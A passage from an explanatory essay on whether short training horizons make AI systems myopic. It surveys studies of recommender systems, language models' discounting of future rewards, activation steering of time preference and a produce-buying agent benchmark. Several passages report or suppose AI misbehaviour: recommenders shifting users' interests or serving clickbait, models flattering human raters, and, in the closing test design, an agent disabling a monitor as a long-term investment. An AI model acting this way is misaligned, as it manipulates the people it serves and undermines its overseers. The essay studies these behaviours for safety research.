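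The remedy did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender, whose suggestions changed what users liked and which users stayed. The outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the result is only about how fast a system exploits it.

The learner in the game had only one adjustable number, so the experiment shows that this can happen this way, but not how often it does in large models. AI firms do run something like an outer loop, though. A firm that trains several versions of a coding agent on hour-long tasks, then releases the one whose clients renew their contracts, is selecting on a year of results. This selection pressure is probably weak, because picking the best of 16 versions only halves the field four times, while ordinary training adjusts the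 model over a very large number of small steps.

### Rewards that already contain the future

A system can also learn step by step from a reward that measures something long. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take the case of a recommender that picks each video by how long it expects the user's whole session to last, as YouTube's did in 2016. The recommender looks myopic, because it chooses one video at a time and never plans a sequence. But the firm keeps repeating a cycle:

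1. The system recommends whatever has the highest predicted session time.
2. The firm records how long the sessions lasted.
3. The firm retrains the predictor on those records and deploys it again.

Step 3 estimates the long-run value of each choice under the current way of choosing, and step 1 then improves on it. This is *policy iteration*, a standard reinforcement learning method. If the predictions are accurate enough, the cycle ends at the same behaviour as full reinforcement learning on session time. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a system's horizon is best thought of as the longest horizon in its metrics.

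The ten-round example behaves the same way. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest predicted total by round ten, and the first predictions come from records of an agent that nearly always worked. Those predictions match the totals that the overseer's approval gave in the MONA example, so the agent again trains three times and then works. If the recorded totals cover only the next three rounds, the agent never trains, however often the designer updates the predictions. In both cases the metric determines the agent's horizon. The records must include some rounds of training, or the predictor can't learn what training leads to.

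Carroll and colleagues say that real recommenders may fall short of this because long-run values are hard to estimate, users change for reasons other than the recommendations, and platforms filter and reorder recommendations before showing them.

A reward can also reflect the future through a person's judgement. If reviewers score each patch by guessing how much maintenance it will need next year, the agent may score best by learning to forecast maintenance itself. It would then reason about the coming year even though its reward arrives within the hour. MONA relies on a similar effect, with the overseer supplying the foresight. It is unclear whether such an agent would care about next year's maintenance or about the reviewers' opinion of it, and the two would lead to different behaviour only where the reviewers were wrong or absent.

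### Myopic systems can still influence people

Even a myopic agent may not show the restraint that defenders of short horizons want. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, while a recommender with a longer horizon avoids it. They also point out that language models can learn to flatter human raters without planning ahead, because raters usually judge one answer at a time.

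A longer horizon lets the system use slower kinds of influence and gives it more time to make up their early losses, but it also makes the system count their long-term damage. In one constructed example, influencing a person gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone gives 1 a step. With a horizon of one step, the influence can't take effect. Influencing the person earns more total reward than leaving them alone at horizons of six to fifteen steps, but less at two to five steps and at sixteen or more. A designer who lengthened the horizon from one step to ten to get rid of clickbait could introduce this kind of influence instead.

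### What language models choose between sooner and later

If training on short tasks made models short-sighted, it might show in how they trade a small reward now against a larger one later. *Utility Engineering* offered models $1,000 now or some multiple of it, from half to thirty times, after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay it estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a *hyperbolic* curve, in which a reward n months away keeps the share

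1 / (1 + kn)

of its value, where k sets how steeply value falls. People's choices also tend to have this shape. The fit improved in larger models, while the fit of the constant discount factor used so far, whose curve is called *exponential*, got worse.

The paper interprets this as a sign that larger models put considerable weight on the future, but a hyperbolic shape alone doesn't show that. A hyperbola is only guaranteed to fall more slowly than an exponential that starts out equally steep. A hyperbola with k at 0.1 per month leaves a reward five years away with 14% of its value, while an exponential that loses 1% a month leaves it with 55%. The paper's main analysis also excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

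Hyperbolic discounting can also reverse an agent's preferences as a choice gets closer, which matters more for investment. With k at 0.1 per month, $1,500 in six months is worth $938 today, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If both offers are two years further off, the $1,500 is worth $375 and the $1,000 is worth $294, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. An agent that weighed its work this way would sincerely plan to untangle the booking site's module in two years, but when the time came it would patch the symptom instead.

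*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found less orderly results with smaller sums, using later rewards of about $25, $55 and $85. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the return on waiting rose, and their choices did not fit standard discounting.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more patient than people, with discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human controls on a 27-question test from psychology. At the human rate, a reward 100 days away keeps about 43% of its value, and at a rate in the middle of the models' range it keeps about 77%. But this patience was unstable; letting models reason before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter one more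 patient.

The same researchers asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline by which the money had to be useful. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model at the centre of their study picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Only frontier models, including the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. A test of patience can therefore measure whether a model understands the question, which is another case of the planning problem.

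Prompts also affect the answers. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that stressed the future and prompts that stressed the present. The reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose the later options when the prompt stressed the future. If a prompt can change a model's time preference, questionnaire results depend on the prompt as well as the model.

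### Changing the preference from inside

Researchers can also shift these choices without changing the prompt. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, recorded the internal activity of Qwen3-32B, an open model, as it processed short-term and long-term answers to the same questions. The average difference between the two gave them a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activity while it answered new questions. They then asked whether somebody should take one sum now or a larger one later, with delays from an hour to ten years. These are the results for one layer of the model at the strongest setting:

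| Change to the model | Average multiple at which waiting becomes worthwhile | Share of answers that chose to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

At a delay of ten years, the multiple was more than 56 times larger after the short-term change than after the long-term one. A random direction of the same strength had smaller effects with no consistent sign. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a similar method to shift the choices of their 4-billion-parameter model both ways, until the text began to degrade at high strengths.

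Mráz and Shenk also tried the change on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day itinerary planning. A moderate push towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed, while a push towards the short term or a very strong push towards the long term lowered it. This is the closest link so far between a shifted time preference and performance in a longer task, but it is weak because planning a trip involves no sacrifice now for a gain later. Long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and systematic than short-term ones, as Mráz and Shenk acknowledge, so the change may have made the model more methodical without making it more patient. In the money questions, the model was advising a user about an offer, which is different from how far ahead the agent's own objective reaches.

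### Do stated choices predict conduct?

*Utility Engineering* checked whether models act on the preferences it measured. It asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and counted how often the answer matched the option the model had ranked highest. The largest models' answers matched more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting takes a single reply, and the model gives up nothing by answering.

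*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) provides the best evidence from a long task. Its agents spend 90 simulated days buying produce for a wholesaler. In some versions of the business, restaurants that receive short deliveries gradually order less, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduce a customer's orders by two-thirds. The agent can invest in keeping a customer by having the system buy any missing produce locally, at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

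Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models for 859 quarters. A fixed buying rule made an average profit of $6,412, and only three models beat it: Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $7,275, Gemini 4 Carbon $7,703 and GPT-6 Astra $7,749. A script based on expert practices made $10,795.

In the nine models the researchers studied closely, agents often did not act on what they wrote. In 107 of the 136 cases where agents wrote down a demand forecast, they stocked less than 60% of it. Customers reacted to shortfalls in 323 quarters. Agents noted the connection in 21.4% of those quarters, and in only 3.7% of the 323 did they also protect every customer within three days of the note. When the researchers replayed some of the episodes with the restocking orders that agents had recommended in their own notes, the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales.

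The study did not test whether these models prefer money now or later, so it can't show whether the more patient ones would have protected customers better. But a forecast an agent writes in its own notes about the decision it faces should predict its conduct better than its answer about a hypothetical $1,000. On present evidence, stated time preferences are not a usable measure of how far ahead an agent will act.

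Bansal and colleagues also trained an open model. In early attempts, rewarding it for restocking single items well raised its daily scores but lowered its 90-day profit. The reward didn't account for delivery fees, ageing stock and shared cash, which link one day's decisions to later results. Critics of proxies predict this kind of neglect, but the reward left out the other products as well as the later days, so the short horizon may not be the main cause.

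They then trained Qwen3.8-27B on the last five to 30 days of recorded quarters, rewarding it when it finished the quarter with more profit than the original run. In full 90-day tests on a new business, the trained model withdrew customers' protection 1.0 times a quarter, down from 5.8 before training. Its recognition of the effects of empty shelves hardly changed, from 84.7% to 85.6%. Training on at most 30 days at a time therefore changed the model's behavior over a full 90 days. However, the test instructions told both versions to protect every customer from the first day, so training may have taught the model to follow a rule rather than look further ahead.

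### What a decisive test would vary and measure

A decisive test would train several copies of one model on the same tasks, changing only how much of the future the reward counts. It would then give every copy new tasks in which investments take different times to pay off, and find the longest payback each copy accepts. In the ten-round example, the investment in training takes 0.20 from the first round and adds 0.08 to each later one, so it pays off within four rounds. If it added only 0.02, the agent would need ten later rounds to recover the 0.20. An agent trained on five-round tasks has adopted the horizon of its reward if it accepts the first investment and refuses the second, whereas accepting both would mean that something other than the reward gave it a longer horizon.

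In Krueger and colleagues' game, we can estimate a learner's effective discount factor by varying how much reward it gives up to cooperate. The learner gains from cooperating only if its discount factor exceeds the reward it gives up, so a learner that cooperates when that amount is 0.3 but not when it is 0.4 behaves as if its discount factor were between the two.

The test also has to rule out bad planning, which it could do by giving half of the copies the correct long-run totals for each choice. As in the produce simulation, each task needs a second version that looks identical at the start but in which the investment is never worthwhile, to distinguish agents that respond to consequences from agents that invest out of habit.

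Testing the model before any reward training would show how much patience it had learned from human text. Researchers could also select one group of copies for long-run results, as in population-based training, and include reviewers' forecasts in the reward for another. If far-sighted behaviour appears in only one of these groups, the researchers will know which route produced it.

The investments should include some that the principal wants, such as practising a skill or tidying code, and some that it doesn't, such as disabling a monitor. Defenders and critics of short horizons have different investments in mind, and short training might suppress one kind more than the other. Asking every copy the questions about money now and later would show whether the answers predict behaviour.

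Such a test would need many runs. In the produce simulation, training raised profit by an estimated $1,489 a quarter, with a standard error of $1,133, based on 12 quarters per version. Bansal and colleagues would have needed about 28 quarters per version for a gain of that size to be two standard errors above zero.
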